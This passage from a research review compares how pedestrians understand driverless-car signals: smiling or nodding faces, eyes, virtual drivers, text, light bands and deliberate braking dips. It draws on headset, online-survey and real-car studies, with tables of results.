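A faster response is not necessarily a better one. In 2022, participants gave the wrong answer to about a quarter of the smiles but only about 5% of the nods. A short delay does a pedestrian little harm when the car is going to stop, which favours the nod for yielding. The case for an emotional expression is stronger for non-yielding, since participants responded faster to emotional expressions in the 2023 experiment and rarely misread the angry face in 2022.

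The 2023 stimuli also included plain green and red circles, but the finding about speed compares only facial expressions with one another, so it does not show whether a face is clearer than a coloured lamp. Even a direct comparison with the circles would reveal little about abstract light bands, because the circles strongly resemble traffic lights.

### Smiles beside symbols, text and lights

Other experiments have compared a smile with different kinds of signal. The best-known smiling car, a design from Swedish industry, has a horizontal line on its front grille that curves upwards when the car is going to stop. Holländer and colleagues tested a version of it alongside the waving robot and the green walking man. Their 32 participants, aged 18 to 45, faced situations where the car's motion was hard to judge because it approached from behind them or slowed for a corner.

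Participants rated the smile 3.0 out of 5 for clarity, well below the green man and yellow hand but slightly above the robot. They gave a display that was off 1.7. Compared with the inactive display, the smile shortened decision times more than the robot did but less than the green man did. People stepped into the road before the car had stopped in 23% of crossings with the smile, about twice as often as with the robot and about half as often as with the green man. They liked the smile's look almost as much as the green man's, so its lower clarity rating was probably not just a matter of taste.

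All of the displays made participants decide faster, but none made them significantly more confident in their decisions. After the experiment, 78% said they had relied on both the display and the car's speed, and 9% on the display alone. Nine of the 32 participants commented that they would be more careful on a real street, for example by waiting until the car had stopped.

A headset experiment in Germany, published in 2019, compared a smile with both text and lights. The 28 participants, mostly Germans in their twenties, stood beside a virtual road and held down a button for as long as they felt safe to cross. Cars came past at 50 km/h, and only one in every seven or eight stopped. There were four displays:

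- a face that began to smile
- the word "WALK"
- a front lamp that turned from green to cyan
- a bar of light that swept across the front of the car.

Averaged over the whole experiment, participants felt safe when a car was yielding for 76.2% of the measured period with text, 74.8% with the smile, 74.4% with the sweeping bar, 74.0% with the lamp and 65.3% with no display. Each display was significantly better than no display, but the four did not differ significantly from one another.

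In the first encounters, however, text did significantly better than the smile, the lamp and the bar. It improved little with practice because it had started high, while the other three improved significantly over nine encounters. This counts against the argument that people understand human-like signals without learning, since people here had to learn what the smile meant on a car, just as they had to learn the two light signals. They could recognise the smile immediately, but it was less obvious whether it was just friendly or meant that the car was about to stop.

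Afterwards, participants looked at screenshots of each display and answered whether they would feel safe to cross.

| Display | "Yes" when the car was yielding | "No" when the car was not yielding |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 27 of 28 | 26 of 28 |
| Smile | 22 of 28 | 20 of 28 |
| Sweeping bar | 17 of 28 | 19 of 28 |
| Front lamp | 18 of 28 | 16 of 28 |

Across the two columns, participants gave the appropriate answer 95% of the time for text, 75% for the smile, 64% for the bar and 61% for the lamp. The smile's lead over the lights could be due to chance. The screenshots also put the bar at a disadvantage because they could not show it moving. The lamp was green when the car was not going to stop, which would mislead anyone thinking of a traffic light. Seven people said they would feel safe crossing in front of that car.

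Text also had the advantage of giving an instruction, "WALK", while the smile and the lights only informed people about the car. The experiment therefore cannot show how much of the text's lead came from using a word and how much from telling people what to do. It also provides little evidence about signals that a car will not yield, because the displays on non-yielding cars stayed in their initial state. Participants felt no more or less safe with those displays than with no display.

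When participants ranked the designs by preference, the smile had the best average rank of the five options, which included no display. Text, the signal people understood best, ranked above only the option with no display. The differences in rank were modest, but they are a reason not to assume that a popular face is a clear one.

Participants in that experiment only pressed a button, and they might have behaved differently if they could walk. *How Do eHMIs Affect Pedestrians' Crossing Behavior?* describes a study in which 24 people wore a headset and a motion-tracking suit and could cross. The displays again made people more willing to cross than they were without a display, and participants held back when cars were not yielding. The researchers concluded that the results resembled those of earlier surveys.

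Rouchitsas and Alm criticise a 2020 design that used a green happy face for yielding and a red sad face for non-yielding. A sad expression normally draws people closer to offer comfort, which is the wrong response to a car that is about to drive past. The design also changed colour and expression together, so even a good result would not have shown which one people were reading.

### Eyes and virtual drivers

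Eyes have produced one of the more favourable results for a human-like signal. In *Eyes on a Car* (2017), Chia-Ming Chang, Toda and colleagues in Japan (a different team from Chang and colleagues in Beijing) turned a virtual car's headlights into eyes that looked at the pedestrian if the car was going to stop. Participants wore headsets and had to work out for themselves what the eyes meant. Their average decision time fell from 2.32 seconds with an ordinary car to 2.03 seconds with the eyes, and they felt safer.

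The gain of 0.29 seconds is modest, about a third of the standard deviation of the decision times (0.85 seconds without the eyes and 0.88 with them). The experiment compared the eyes only with no signal, so a lamp that came on at the same moment might have helped as much.

Furuya, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Vehicle Visual Embodiment for Pedestrian Interactions in Crossing Scenarios*, tested a whole virtual person in the driver's seat. In the United States, 26 people aged 18 to 66 wore headsets and walked over a virtual zebra crossing. The approaching car had no driver, a driver who stared straight ahead, or a driver who turned their head 15 degrees to look at the pedestrian. Participants knew from the briefing that the figure was an interface, not a human driver, and they practised with all three versions.

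Of the 26 people, 25 preferred the driver who looked at them. When asked why, 18 mentioned being seen or acknowledged. Yet the looking driver did not make people feel significantly safer or change how soon they stepped out, compared with an empty seat. The staring driver had a statistically significant effect on timing, but the average differences were no more than 0.15 seconds. Fifteen people liked the staring driver least, and the other 11 liked the empty seat least.

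The preference is striking because the driver's gaze did not indicate whether the car would stop. The driver looked at the pedestrian just as much when the car drove on, so a pedestrian who treated the gaze as permission to cross would have been wrong in half of the trials, though the car hit nobody. Furuya and colleagues deliberately left out any explicit message, noting that drivers in some western European countries are expected not to direct pedestrians, in case they misjudge the traffic. The experiment therefore measured how much people liked being noticed, not whether they understood a signal to cross.

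Four participants suggested adding social behaviour such as gestures, and ten suggested other additions, including front brake lights and a display of the car's speed.

Two studies from 2018 also included human-like signals among several designs, with less encouraging results. Mahadevan and colleagues tested a waving hand attached to the vehicle, and Rouchitsas and Alm count that study among those with discouraging results for human-like signals. Chia-Ming Chang's team used videos to compare which designs people preferred, and Holländer and colleagues report that text was one of the favourites.

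Rouchitsas and Alm offer two explanations for why eyes, smiles and hands had generally done poorly in earlier studies. Most designs used crude drawings or detached hands that looked little like a real driver's signals. Most also put the signals on the headlights, grille, bonnet or roof, while pedestrians look for a driver behind the windscreen. If they are right, a realistic head behind the windscreen should do better.

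The evidence for this is mixed. The waving robot in Munich was in the right place but got the lowest clarity rating of the three active displays, although it wasn't realistic. The Swedish head had a recognisable face, but raters gave it only 1.6 out of 4 for realism. The same head produced both the clear nod and the ambiguous smile, so choosing the right expression seems to matter at least as much as realism. Nobody in the Swedish experiment saw the head on a car, so the experiment did not test the effect of position. In *On face value*, Large, Harvey and colleagues took a car with a human face display onto the road, where people's reactions depend on noticing the face.

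### What was compared, and who did best

Several of these experiments compared a human-like signal only with another human-like signal or with no signal. Holländer and colleagues also included symbols, and Mahadevan and colleagues included a strip of LEDs as well as the waving hand. The figures above comparing smiles with abstract lights all come from the 2019 German experiment, so they are based on 28 people and two light designs, one of which used green confusingly.

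The 2022 Swedish experiment tests comprehension most directly, because participants had only the face to go on. Decision times are a less direct measure, and Furuya and colleagues' clearest result concerns only preference. Their participants had practised with the virtual drivers beforehand, whereas participants in Holländer and colleagues' study, *Eyes on a Car* and the Swedish experiment had to interpret the signals without help.

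| Study | Gesture signal | Compared with | Measure | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Ghost on the Windshield* | Nod | Smile | Accuracy | Nod |
| *Smiles and Angry Faces vs. Nods and Head Shakes* | Smile and angry face | Nod and head shake | Decision time | Smile and angry face |
| Holländer and colleagues | Smiling grille and waving robot | Green man and yellow hand | Rated clarity | Green man and yellow hand |
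| German headset experiment, 2019 | Smile | Text | Feeling safe at first encounter | Text |
| German headset experiment, 2019 | Smile | Front lamp and sweeping bar | Feeling safe, averaged over all encounters | No clear difference |
| German headset experiment, 2019 | Smile | Text, lamp and bar | Preference | Smile, narrowly |
| *Eyes on a Car* | Eyes | No signal | Decision time | Eyes |
| Furuya and colleagues | Virtual driver who looks at the pedestrian | Staring driver and empty seat | Preference | Driver who looks |

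## Surveys of untrained readers and studies of learning

The experiments described so far mostly had around 30 participants. With online surveys, researchers can show the same kinds of design to more than a thousand people in dozens of countries and ask what an unfamiliar signal means to them at first sight. These surveys cannot establish whether people would step into the road, because respondents look at a picture on a screen, take as long as they like and risk nothing by being wrong. When researchers tested signals with video instead of still scenes, participants became more cautious and relied less on the signal. Even those who understood the message did not always follow it.

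### First impressions of the car industry's designs

In *Survey on eHMI concepts*, Bazilinskyy, Dodou and de Winter (2019) showed paid online respondents 28 images, videos and patent drawings of 22 designs that companies had published. After removing careless answers, they had 1,466 respondents from 72 countries, including 620 from Venezuela, where an economic crisis had pushed many people into online piecework. For each item, respondents rated the clarity of the car's instructions from one to five and wrote what message they thought the car was showing.

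Respondents found words clearest. The top four items all carried text, such as "go ahead" or "Safe to Cross". The top item was a video of a Daimler concept car that displays "go ahead" on its bumper while its headlights turn into animated eyes. A video of a projected zebra crossing scored 4.33, the best score for a design without words.

The eyes probably contributed little to that first place, because a still image of the same words without eyes also reached the top four, with an average of 4.43. Human-like designs did less well without text. A video of a car with eyes and coloured lights ranked 12th and a video of a smiling grille 14th, while still images of the two came 19th and 20th. The car with eyes turned its lights red as it stopped, which may have confused people who associate red with "wait". None of the companies had proposed a waving hand or a nod.

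Overall, respondents understood lights less well than the human-like designs, even though all five light-only items were videos, a format that had made the eyes and the smile easier to understand. This comparison is rough because the videos differed in content. Some showed pedestrians crossing safely, which reveals the signal's meaning, while three of the five light videos showed real traffic, where the signal's purpose was harder to identify.

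The ratings also measure how clear people thought a signal was, not whether they understood it correctly. The written answers could have shown that, but the researchers counted words in them instead of marking them right or wrong. The count did reveal one misunderstanding, in which some respondents described the signals as sensors or as scanning the street, mainly when there was no text and especially when the design used lights. No more than 8% did so for any one design, and some of them may have meant that the car had sensed the pedestrian, which is close to the intended message.

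### Words against plain colours

The same team ran a more controlled survey a few weeks later. They put a small display on a photograph of a car in Delft and varied only the display's text and colour. The 1,319 respondents whose answers they kept said whether they would feel safe to cross.

| Display | Green: "yes" | Red: "yes" | White: "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "WALK" | 85.6% | 63.8% | 80.7% |
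| "WILL STOP" | 69.5% | 56.9% | 66.2% |
| No text | 24.7% | 19.6% | 14.7% |

When the displays had no text, only about 5% more people chose to cross for green than for red. About a quarter of respondents were unsure what the displays without text meant. One asked, "for whom is red?", and another thought that red meant the car had stopped completely. Bazilinskyy and colleagues also describe a 2017 experiment in which a car showed a still green light while waiting and a fast-moving red one while driving. Participants thought green meant the car was going and red meant it was stopping. A pedestrian who makes that mistake could walk in front of a moving car.

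The survey probably understates the effect of colour, because the blank displays looked like switched-off screens rather than lamps, and many respondents had trouble telling the green from white. The answers were also noisy. Between 17% and 20% of respondents said they would feel safe crossing in front of a car that displayed "DON'T WALK" or "WON'T STOP", and it is hard to know how many had misunderstood and how many were answering without paying attention.

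An earlier American survey also found coloured lights unclear. Fridman, Mehler and colleagues (2017), in *To Walk or Not to Walk*, showed 200 online workers, mostly in the United States and India, a photograph of an approaching car with 30 animated designs by graduate students. Twenty of the designs were meant to say that it was safe to walk. At least 80% of respondents understood six of these, but for eight others more than half were unsure or took the signal to mean "don't walk". The word "WALK" was the least ambiguous, while most respondents could not tell what green or red headlamps and light strips meant. No design was clear to everyone, even though conditions were close to ideal: the researchers hired only workers with good records, and respondents had no traffic or telephone to distract them.

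When people first see a signal, they understand words best, and plain lights are among the signals they understand least. The surveys offer only modest support for human-like signals, and none for hand gestures in particular.

### How many encounters a light takes to learn

Pedestrians may learn to understand a signal that puzzles them at first. Lee, Madigan and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to interpret novel eHMI*, measured this in Leeds with 40 people aged 19 to 34. Participants stood in a room with a street projected around them and walked across between two approaching cars if they felt comfortable. For half of them, the second car sometimes showed a cyan light band that pulsed slowly as it braked. For the other half, it flashed its headlights, which British drivers often do to mean "after you", although the Highway Code tells them not to. The researchers did not explain either signal.

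Each person saw their signal 36 times, in three blocks of 12, mixed with cars that slowed without a signal and cars that did not slow. The paper's appendix gives start times, from which one can calculate how much sooner people set off, on average, when a slowing car showed the signal.

| Encounters with the signal | Time gained with the new light band | Time gained with flashing headlights |
|---|---|---|
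| 1 to 12 | 0.04 seconds | 1.43 seconds |
| 13 to 24 | 0.26 seconds | 0.89 seconds |
| 25 to 36 | 0.27 seconds | 0.95 seconds |

The light band made almost no difference in the first block of 12 encounters, then saved about a quarter of a second and improved no further. Lee and colleagues conclude that people needed at least one block to learn the signal. They do not report a separate test of the improvement between blocks, and with only 20 people per signal, some of the improvement could be chance. The headlights' advantage shrank after the first block largely because participants also became quicker to cross in front of slowing cars that showed no signal.

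Participants could see the headlights from about 31 metres and the band from about 28. A braking car that had been travelling at 48 km/h covers that difference in roughly 0.3 seconds, so visibility explains only part of the gap. Familiarity probably explains much of the rest. This is encouraging for lights in the long run, because flashing headlights are just as arbitrary a signal for "after you" as a pulsing band, and people have evidently learned to act on them at once. However, they had years in traffic to learn the headlight signal.

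Pedestrians respond sooner to a light signal if it has been explained to them. Liu, Hirayama and Watanabe argued in *Importance of Instruction for Pedestrian-automated Driving Car Interaction* (2021) that pedestrians need to know the reasoning behind a signal to read it correctly. *Learning a Simple Directional eHMI* (2026) describes a headset experiment with 30 people, half of whom first watched a three-minute video about a light strip on the windscreen. When the car was going to yield, part of the strip brightened and moved towards the pedestrian's side. People who had seen the video signalled their intention to cross 1.35 seconds sooner with the strip than without it, and the others did so 0.48 seconds sooner.

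At first, the strip did not make the untrained group feel any safer. *Directional Light-based External Human-Machine Interface with Onboarding* (2026), a longer account of the same experiment, reports eight encounters with each kind of car. The published model implies that between the sixth and seventh encounters, the strip began to improve the untrained group's feeling of safety as much as the trained group's. That is faster than in Leeds, but it reflects how safe people felt, not how well they understood the signal. The published results also exclude the cars that did not yield, so they do not show whether the video made anyone too ready to cross.

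### Learning over several days

Dozens of crossings in one afternoon don't represent daily life well, so some researchers have spread the encounters over several sessions. In *A Longitudinal Video Study on Communicating Status and Intent*, Faas, Kao and Baumann (2020) had participants watch videos in three sessions. A later study with 21 participants, *Pedestrians' Crossing Decisions While Interacting with Automated Vehicles*, held three sessions in a controlled outdoor setting. With experience, participants felt safer crossing close to a yielding car when it displayed its status, what it had detected and its intention to yield.

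*Longitudinal Effects of External Communication of Automated Vehicles* (Colley, Kornmüller and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in Germany in which 24 people aged 20 to 35 crossed a virtual street on three days within a week, with and without a pulsing cyan band on the cars. Participants rated how well they understood the cars at 4.16 out of 5 with the band and 3.69 without it. Their ratings also rose from 3.74 on the first day to 4.11 on the third, but the researchers report no sign that understanding rose faster for cars with the band. Participants may have been getting used to the simulation and to the way the cars drove, rather than learning the band.

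Over the three days, though, the band increasingly influenced participants' decisions to cross. Overall, Colley and colleagues recorded slightly fewer collisions when cars had the band than when they did not. On the last day, however, when some of the traffic had human drivers, more participants collided with cars that had the band. Collisions were rare, so this could be chance, but other evidence is consistent with it. Lee and colleagues describe a simulator experiment from 2020 in which people repeatedly met a signal that worked. When the signal then came on in a car that was not slowing, about 35% of them walked into the road.

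### Whether a head start matters

People learned a light in about a dozen encounters in the laboratory, where learning is unusually easy. Participants saw one signal many times within an hour, gave it their full attention and could watch each car stop. On a street, a pedestrian may glance at a car for a second, meet the next one a month later and never find out whether they read the first one correctly. The initial advantage of gestures may therefore still matter, although someone who lives where driverless taxis are common could meet a dozen in a few days.

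Tourists and residents of towns with few driverless cars may cross in front of these cars too rarely to get much practice with their signals. Children have had less time to learn any signals, and younger ones cannot read the words that adults find clearest. Children are also missing from the evidence, since Bazilinskyy and colleagues excluded anyone under 18 and the youngest participant in the Leeds experiment was 19.

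The effect of not understanding a signal depends on what newcomers do instead. In the first block in Leeds, people who did not yet know the light band crossed at about the same time as they did with no signal, so they missed its benefit but were no worse off. A gesture that people misread can do more harm, as the "no" wave did in Beijing when participants took it for an invitation. Red and green lights carry a similar risk because people already have ideas about what they mean. For newcomers, a light with no prior meaning may be safer than a signal they misread, even though it is less helpful.

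Pedestrians do not necessarily understand gestures better than lights at first, and any early advantage may not last. None of the longer studies of lights tested a gesture over the same number of encounters, so the evidence on learning gestures comes from short experiments. In the German headset experiment of 2019, people needed practice with the smile just as they did with the two lights. In the Beijing experiment, participants became quicker at reading both the light and the walking gesture within three encounters.

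Supporters of lights reply that with a single standard, pedestrians would need to learn only one code for all cars. If one light code takes about 12 encounters to learn, five manufacturers with five codes would require about 60, and pedestrians would have to avoid confusing them. *Not all explicit cues help communicate* (Lyu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which cars carried inconsistent signals, and people found the signals less clear, took longer to decide and had to look at them more. Fridman and colleagues also worry about a transition in which only some cars have signals and only some pedestrians know what they mean.

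A standard signal would greatly help regular pedestrians, but it would help visitors only if their home countries used it too. Bazilinskyy and colleagues argue that even a universal signal should make sense without training, because people under stress tend to fall back on their first habits instead of what they learned later. The argument for standardisation applies to gestures as well as lights. Regulators could require every car to use the same nod, which newcomers could recognise and everyone else could learn from each car they met.

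## Experiments with the car's own movement as a gesture

A driverless car can signal to pedestrians without a screen by dipping its front end, like a nod. It can also brake earlier and harder than necessary so that people notice, stop well short of a crossing to leave the pedestrian more room, or move sideways in its lane. Supporters hope pedestrians will understand these signals without being taught, because pedestrians already judge cars by how they move. Deliberate dips helped pedestrians in virtual reality but had no effect when a researcher in Germany tried them on a real car.

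### How drivers gesture with their cars

A car's movement always conveys something about the driver's intention, but drivers make some movements specifically to communicate. *Human-Vehicle Interfaces* (Risto, Emmenegger and colleagues, 2017) calls these movement gestures and argues that designers of driverless cars need to understand them. *Designing Motion* (Brown, Laurier and Vinkhuyzen, 2022), a study of traffic video from India, Spain, France, Chile and the United States, also describes movement as a way of communicating that road users combine with the formal rules.

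Pedestrians cannot see what a driver intends, so they have to guess whether a movement was meant for them. *Hacking Nonverbal Communication Between Pedestrians and Vehicles in Virtual Reality* (Schmidt, Terwilliger and colleagues, United States, 2019) tested how readily people make that guess. Each of the 22 participants walked across a virtual street 15 times, and the approaching car moved differently each time. Some cars yielded by slowing from 20 km/h to 3 km/h in three seconds and then rolling gently towards the crossing. Others broke the usual conventions, including one that stood still but lurched forward whenever the participant looked at it.

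Participants mostly thought that cars that yielded or behaved oddly were reacting to them, but they thought this much less often about cars that kept a constant speed. People therefore tend to treat a change of speed as addressed to them, although they may misread it. When one car accelerated into a participant's path, that person decided it must originally have been stopping for something else. Participants often attributed hostile driving to negligence.

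Speeding up may confuse people, even though it is an obvious way for a car to show that it will not yield. A car that accelerated to 15 km/h surprised twice as many participants as cars that slowed to that speed or held it throughout, though several people attributed their surprise to its unusually slow start. An online study published in 2021 examined sideways movement, which has no obvious meaning. A car that moves away from the kerb could be giving the pedestrian space to cross or making room to drive past.

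### Why a braking car dips

When a car brakes, the slowing force acts where the tyres grip the road, about half a metre below the car's centre of mass. This shifts weight from the rear wheels to the front. The weight shifted equals *m* × *a* × *h* / *L*, where *m* is the car's mass, *a* its deceleration, *h* the height of its centre of mass and *L* the distance between the axles. The front springs compress and the rear springs extend, so the body tilts forwards, a movement engineers call pitch.

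Braking a 1,500 kg car at 3 m/s² shifts about 920 newtons of load to the front wheels, lowers the front by nearly 2 cm and tilts the body by about 0.8 degrees. These figures assume a centre of mass 55 cm above the road, axles 2.7 metres apart, and springs that give 1 cm for every 500 newtons on an axle. Carmakers often design the suspension to reduce this dipping and tilting.

The front of a car dips almost as soon as it starts braking, whereas the loss of speed builds up gradually. A car travelling at 30 km/h and braking gently, at 1.73 m/s², loses only about a tenth of its speed in the first half second. People are also poor at seeing deceleration directly. They compare a car's speed at two moments, as Lau, Nguyen and colleagues explain in *From Visions to Reality* (2024), so gentle braking takes longer to notice. In principle, a pedestrian could notice that a car is braking sooner from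 the dip than from the change in speed.

However, the front of the example car naturally dips by only about 1 cm under the same gentle braking. From 27.5 metres, that is close to the finest detail normal eyesight can resolve, though people can sometimes notice smaller movements. To make the dip easier to see, active pitch uses the suspension to lower the front on command, exaggerating a cue that people already associate with braking. A patent application published in 2020, *Method and system for indicating an autonomous kinematic action of a vehicle*, covers raising or lowering the front of a car to show what the car is doing or about to do.

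*Different feedback strategies* describes an experiment on a German motorway with 36 participants, in which a prototype car pitched and rolled to inform some of its drivers. Pitching meant that the car had detected a vehicle ahead. A pedestrian who saw the same movement on a city street could easily take it as an invitation to cross.

### Dips and hard braking in virtual reality

A virtual reality experiment published in 2020, from a European Union research project, varied the dip of the car's front end separately from its braking. The 30 participants waited to cross while lines of cars drove past at 30 km/h, until one car slowed down for them. The researchers combined three braking patterns with four pitch conditions, including an early dip and a stronger dip than usual.

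Hard braking at the start shortened the time people needed to understand that the car was yielding. An early or stronger dip of the car's front also affected when they crossed, especially when the car braked defensively, as a cautious driver would. The researchers thought active pitch, where the car tilts itself deliberately, might add to the effect of hard initial braking. They wanted further tests because pedestrians connect a car's pitch with how it seems to be moving, so a deep dip on a car that is barely slowing could look wrong or make the braking seem harder than it is.

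How early a car brakes and how hard it brakes affect pedestrians differently. Lau and colleagues describe a 2020 virtual reality experiment by Fuest and colleagues in which pedestrians preferred a car that started to slow 25 metres away to one that started at 16 metres, but took longer to recognise that the early car was yielding. *Interaction between pedestrians and automated vehicles* compares strong braking that then eases off, which pedestrians might detect sooner, with gentle braking that becomes stronger, which might be more comfortable for passengers.

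The most useful evidence on active pitch comes from *Evaluation of communication between automated vehicles and pedestrians*, a 2023 dissertation from the University of Freiburg in Germany that covers five studies. One, in virtual reality, compared an active dip, an eHMI and the two together. All three shortened the time pedestrians took to decide to cross, and the results suggested that the combination worked best. Another study considered sending the two signals in stages, depending on the car's distance.

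### The dip on a real car

The researcher then moved from virtual reality to a real car in a controlled hidden-driver study. The car signalled to pedestrians with an eHMI, a sound or one of three pitch motions, and optical tracking equipment recorded how the pedestrians moved. The eHMI and the sound both had a positive effect on crossing behaviour, but the pitch motions had none.

This experiment comes closest to directly comparing a car's dip with an added signal, and the dip did worse. A small sample or large differences between people can hide a real effect, and the dissertation reports that crossing behaviour varied greatly from person to person. But the same experiment detected effects of the eHMI and the sound, so any benefit from the dip was probably smaller. The result is weaker evidence about lights in particular, since an eHMI can also use words or symbols.

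The contrast with virtual reality has several possible explanations. A designer can make a virtual car dip as deeply as needed, while a real suspension can move only a few centimetres. A real car also dips when it brakes, so pedestrians have to tell an active dip from the natural one. The test method itself may also affect the results. *Comparison of methods to evaluate the influence of an automated vehicle* repeated one experiment in virtual reality, with a hidden driver, and with two kinds of video, because nobody knew how far results carried over between settings.

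### Light and braking together

In an experiment separate from their headset study, Lau and colleagues tested a light band and two styles of braking on the same real van. On a test track in Braunschweig, Germany, 43 participants stood at the roadside while the van, with its driver hidden, approached at 30 km/h. It braked either gently from 27.5 metres away or harder from 20 metres, and in both cases stopped 7.5 metres short of them. A cyan band under the windscreen was off, steadily lit or pulsing. The steady light meant only that the van was driving itself, while the pulse, which always began at 27.5 metres, meant that it would yield.

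Participants started to cross an average of 1.52 seconds after braking began when the band pulsed, 2.50 seconds when it was off and 2.66 seconds when it was steady. These times count from the start of braking, and late braking began 7.5 metres further on, which takes 0.9 seconds at 30 km/h. Adding 0.9 seconds to the late-braking times gives a fairer comparison with early braking. Without that adjustment, participants seemed to start much sooner when the van braked late.

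| Light band | Braking | Start after braking began | Start after the van was 27.5 metres away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Early and gentle | 3.06 seconds | 3.06 seconds |
| Off | Late and harder | 1.94 seconds | 2.84 seconds |
| Pulsing | Early and gentle | 1.96 seconds | 1.96 seconds |
| Pulsing | Late and harder | 1.08 seconds | 1.98 seconds |

When the light band pulsed, people set off about two seconds after the pulse began, regardless of how the van braked. When the band was off, they set off 0.2 seconds sooner if the van braked harder, even though the harder braking started later. That difference could be due to chance, since the published test statistics imply a p-value of about 0.17. With either kind of braking, people set off about a second sooner when the band pulsed.

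The light clearly beat ordinary braking, but the test conditions favored it. The researchers had explained and demonstrated the light beforehand, and its pulse always matched what the van did. Participants wore ear muffs, so they could not hear the van slow down. Lau and colleagues deliberately avoided aggressive braking, so they did not test exaggerated braking as a signal. The van was also large, and *Study in the Hi-Drive project* (2025), from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), where the team works, reports that pedestrians find large vehicles more threatening.

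When the light pulsed before the van braked, seven of the 43 participants walked out before the braking began. They had understood the light correctly and acted on it alone. Participants as a group rated their trust lower with this sequence (5.23 out of 7) than when the pulse and the braking began together (5.84). Without the pulse, the style of braking made no significant difference to trust.

Light signals are less clear to pedestrians who can't see the car slowing. *A Study on the Effects of the Dynamic Features of Light-Based eHMI* (2026) found that participants who saw light signals without any deceleration were almost evenly split over whether they could cross. It recommends using lights to support text instead of relying on them alone.

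### When the car creeps forward

Most of the evidence on braking as a signal comes from fairly simple manoeuvres, as Harkin points out in *Interaction at Intersections*, a dissertation about turning cars. In *Pedestrian interactions with automated vehicles*, Madigan, Lee and colleagues (2023) tested a more complex one, at a crossroads where a car might turn or drive straight on. In Leeds, 38 people aged 22 to 58 each made 52 crossings in a room-sized simulator, half of them with a zebra crossing. The yielding car first stopped at the junction and then edged towards the pedestrian for four seconds. In half of the yielding trials, a cyan band around the windscreen began to pulse as the car moved off.

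The car's yielding behaviour was the most important source of information, followed by the zebra crossing. The light had the most effect where there was no zebra crossing, leading people to cross earlier and more of them to cross while the car was still moving.

That ranking does not mean that motion is a clearer signal than light. It was safe to cross in front of yielding cars but not non-yielding ones, so the car's behaviour was bound to have a large effect. The light appeared only on yielding cars, and its effect was measured against yielding cars without it. The more informative result is that the light helped when the right of way was unclear and a creeping car's movement could be read in two ways. Şahin İppoliti and colleagues, who studied everyday driving in Boston, similarly argue that driverless cars may need more than motion in ambiguous situations.

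### Car parts that change shape

Some designers want the car to make movements that are not part of ordinary driving. *Shape-Changing Interfaces as eHMIs* criticizes most light and sound signals for being abstract and having to be learned. It takes inspiration from animals, which show their intentions through posture and gesture. *Bio-inspired intent communication for automated vehicles* (2021) has the same starting point. In *Shape-Changing Interfaces in the Automotive Context*, Dey, de Zeeuw and colleagues (2022) present a classification to help designers develop such signals, which they describe as intuitive and based on gesture.

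Few researchers have studied these designs so far, and experiments are needed to show whether they are intuitive. People may recognise a crouch or a raised crest at once and still not know what it means on a car, as happened with the smile. The designs are also gesture signals only in a loose sense, because their meaning comes from animal bodies instead of human ones.

### A gesture, or braking made visible?

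A car dips when it brakes because its springs compress, so this dip belongs with the other motion cues. If the suspension deepens the dip during braking, it exaggerates a real sign that the car is slowing. The 2020 patent application would allow a dip that starts before the car slows. This is the clearest case of a gesture, but it gives a pedestrian the least assurance, because the car could dip and then drive on.

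The meaning of the Freiburg road result depends on whether an active dip counts as a gesture or a motion cue. If it is a gesture, the result is evidence that at least one kind of gesture does worse than an added eHMI. If it is a motion cue, the result shows only that making the braking more visible added little, and it is not evidence about waves or displayed nods. Natural dips also complicate the baseline. In *Augmented reality for supporting the interaction between pedestrians and automated vehicles*, for example, the virtual car tilted slightly forward whenever it slowed, so any benefit from a signal in such an experiment is in addition to any effect of the dip.

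Eisele and Petzoldt, in *Effects of a frontal brake light on pedestrians' willingness to cross*, used online videos to study a brake light on the front of the car. Like a deepened dip of the car's nose, the light shows pedestrians that the car is braking, but not whether it will stop or for whom. Testing both on the same car would compare a gesture with a light that carries the same message.

Researchers would also have to ask people what they saw, because crossing times alone don't show why someone set off sooner when a car dipped. The person may have taken the dip for a courteous nod, or may have noticed that the car was braking hard.

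## Studies with real cars

The active dip helped pedestrians in virtual reality but had no effect when tested on a real car, and gestures and lights could also lose their advantages. Several research teams have tested signals on real cars, usually with the driver hidden. Pedestrians who had received no explanation mostly did not understand an abstract light. They understood a display with a face and words much better, but a picture of a car with similar words was about as clear.

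### What a hidden driver adds

In England, Large and colleagues made a costume out of reinforced cardboard and seat fabric that made the front seat of a Nissan Leaf look empty while somebody drove it. The driver looked out through a slot covered with thin black cloth and steered with both hands below window level. A second researcher sat in the back like a robotaxi passenger and switched the signals by hand.

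Pedestrians near a real car can be hurt if they misjudge it, and they may be in a hurry. They cross in groups, copy each other and look at their phones. Nobody has asked them to judge a signal, so many never notice it. Some behave in ways researchers would not think to simulate. Large and colleagues cite North American studies in which people were aggressive towards the car or played with it to test its sensors.

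Researchers could also use the method to test signals in rain or darkness, but the Nottingham team drove only in daylight on dry, bright days. Safety also limits what researchers can test. The hidden driver stopped for everyone who wanted to cross, so the study provides no evidence about cars that don't yield. The team did not record the car's speed or braking, which varied depending on when people reached the crossing.

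The disguise also does not convince everybody. Of the 64 pedestrians who answered the team's survey, 33 thought the car was driving itself, 20 were unsure and 11 thought it was not.

### A face, a picture of a car and a strip of light

The Nottingham car drove the same loop around the university campus on three days, past three zebra crossings and one unmarked crossing point. The researchers compared three blue-green displays with no signal:

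- The face appeared on a panel of lights at the front of the bonnet and looked from side to side. When somebody was waiting, its eyes stopped on that side, it smiled, and a speech bubble read "I am giving way".
- The car motif used the same panel to show a picture of a car and the words "giving way". A strip of lights above the windscreen also showed which side the pedestrian was on.
- The abstract strip used only the lights above the windscreen. A moving spot imitated the pupil of an eye, then shrank and blinked when the car was giving way.

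The team filmed 520 pedestrians. Each survey respondent answered questions about the display they had seen. Two-thirds of the respondents were aged 18 to 24.

| Measure | Face | Car motif | Abstract strip | No signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People filmed | 276 | 71 | 74 | 99 |
| Average time spent looking at the car | 2.9 seconds | 2.3 seconds | 1.9 seconds | 1.9 seconds |
| Found the message clear | 15 of 23 | 14 of 23 | At most 3 of 18 | – |
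| Felt confident of its meaning | 15 of 23 | 16 of 23 | 4 of 18 | – |
| Trusted the message | 12 of 23 | 16 of 23 | 5 of 18 | – |
| Average liking, out of 5 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 3.6 | – |

People looked at the car significantly longer when it showed the face than in any other condition. They also took longest to cross when they saw the face, averaging 8.5 seconds, compared with 8.0 for the car motif and 7.6 for no signal. Large and colleagues attribute the extra time to curiosity, and some pedestrians stopped in the road to photograph the car. A display that holds people's attention while they cross could distract them from other traffic.

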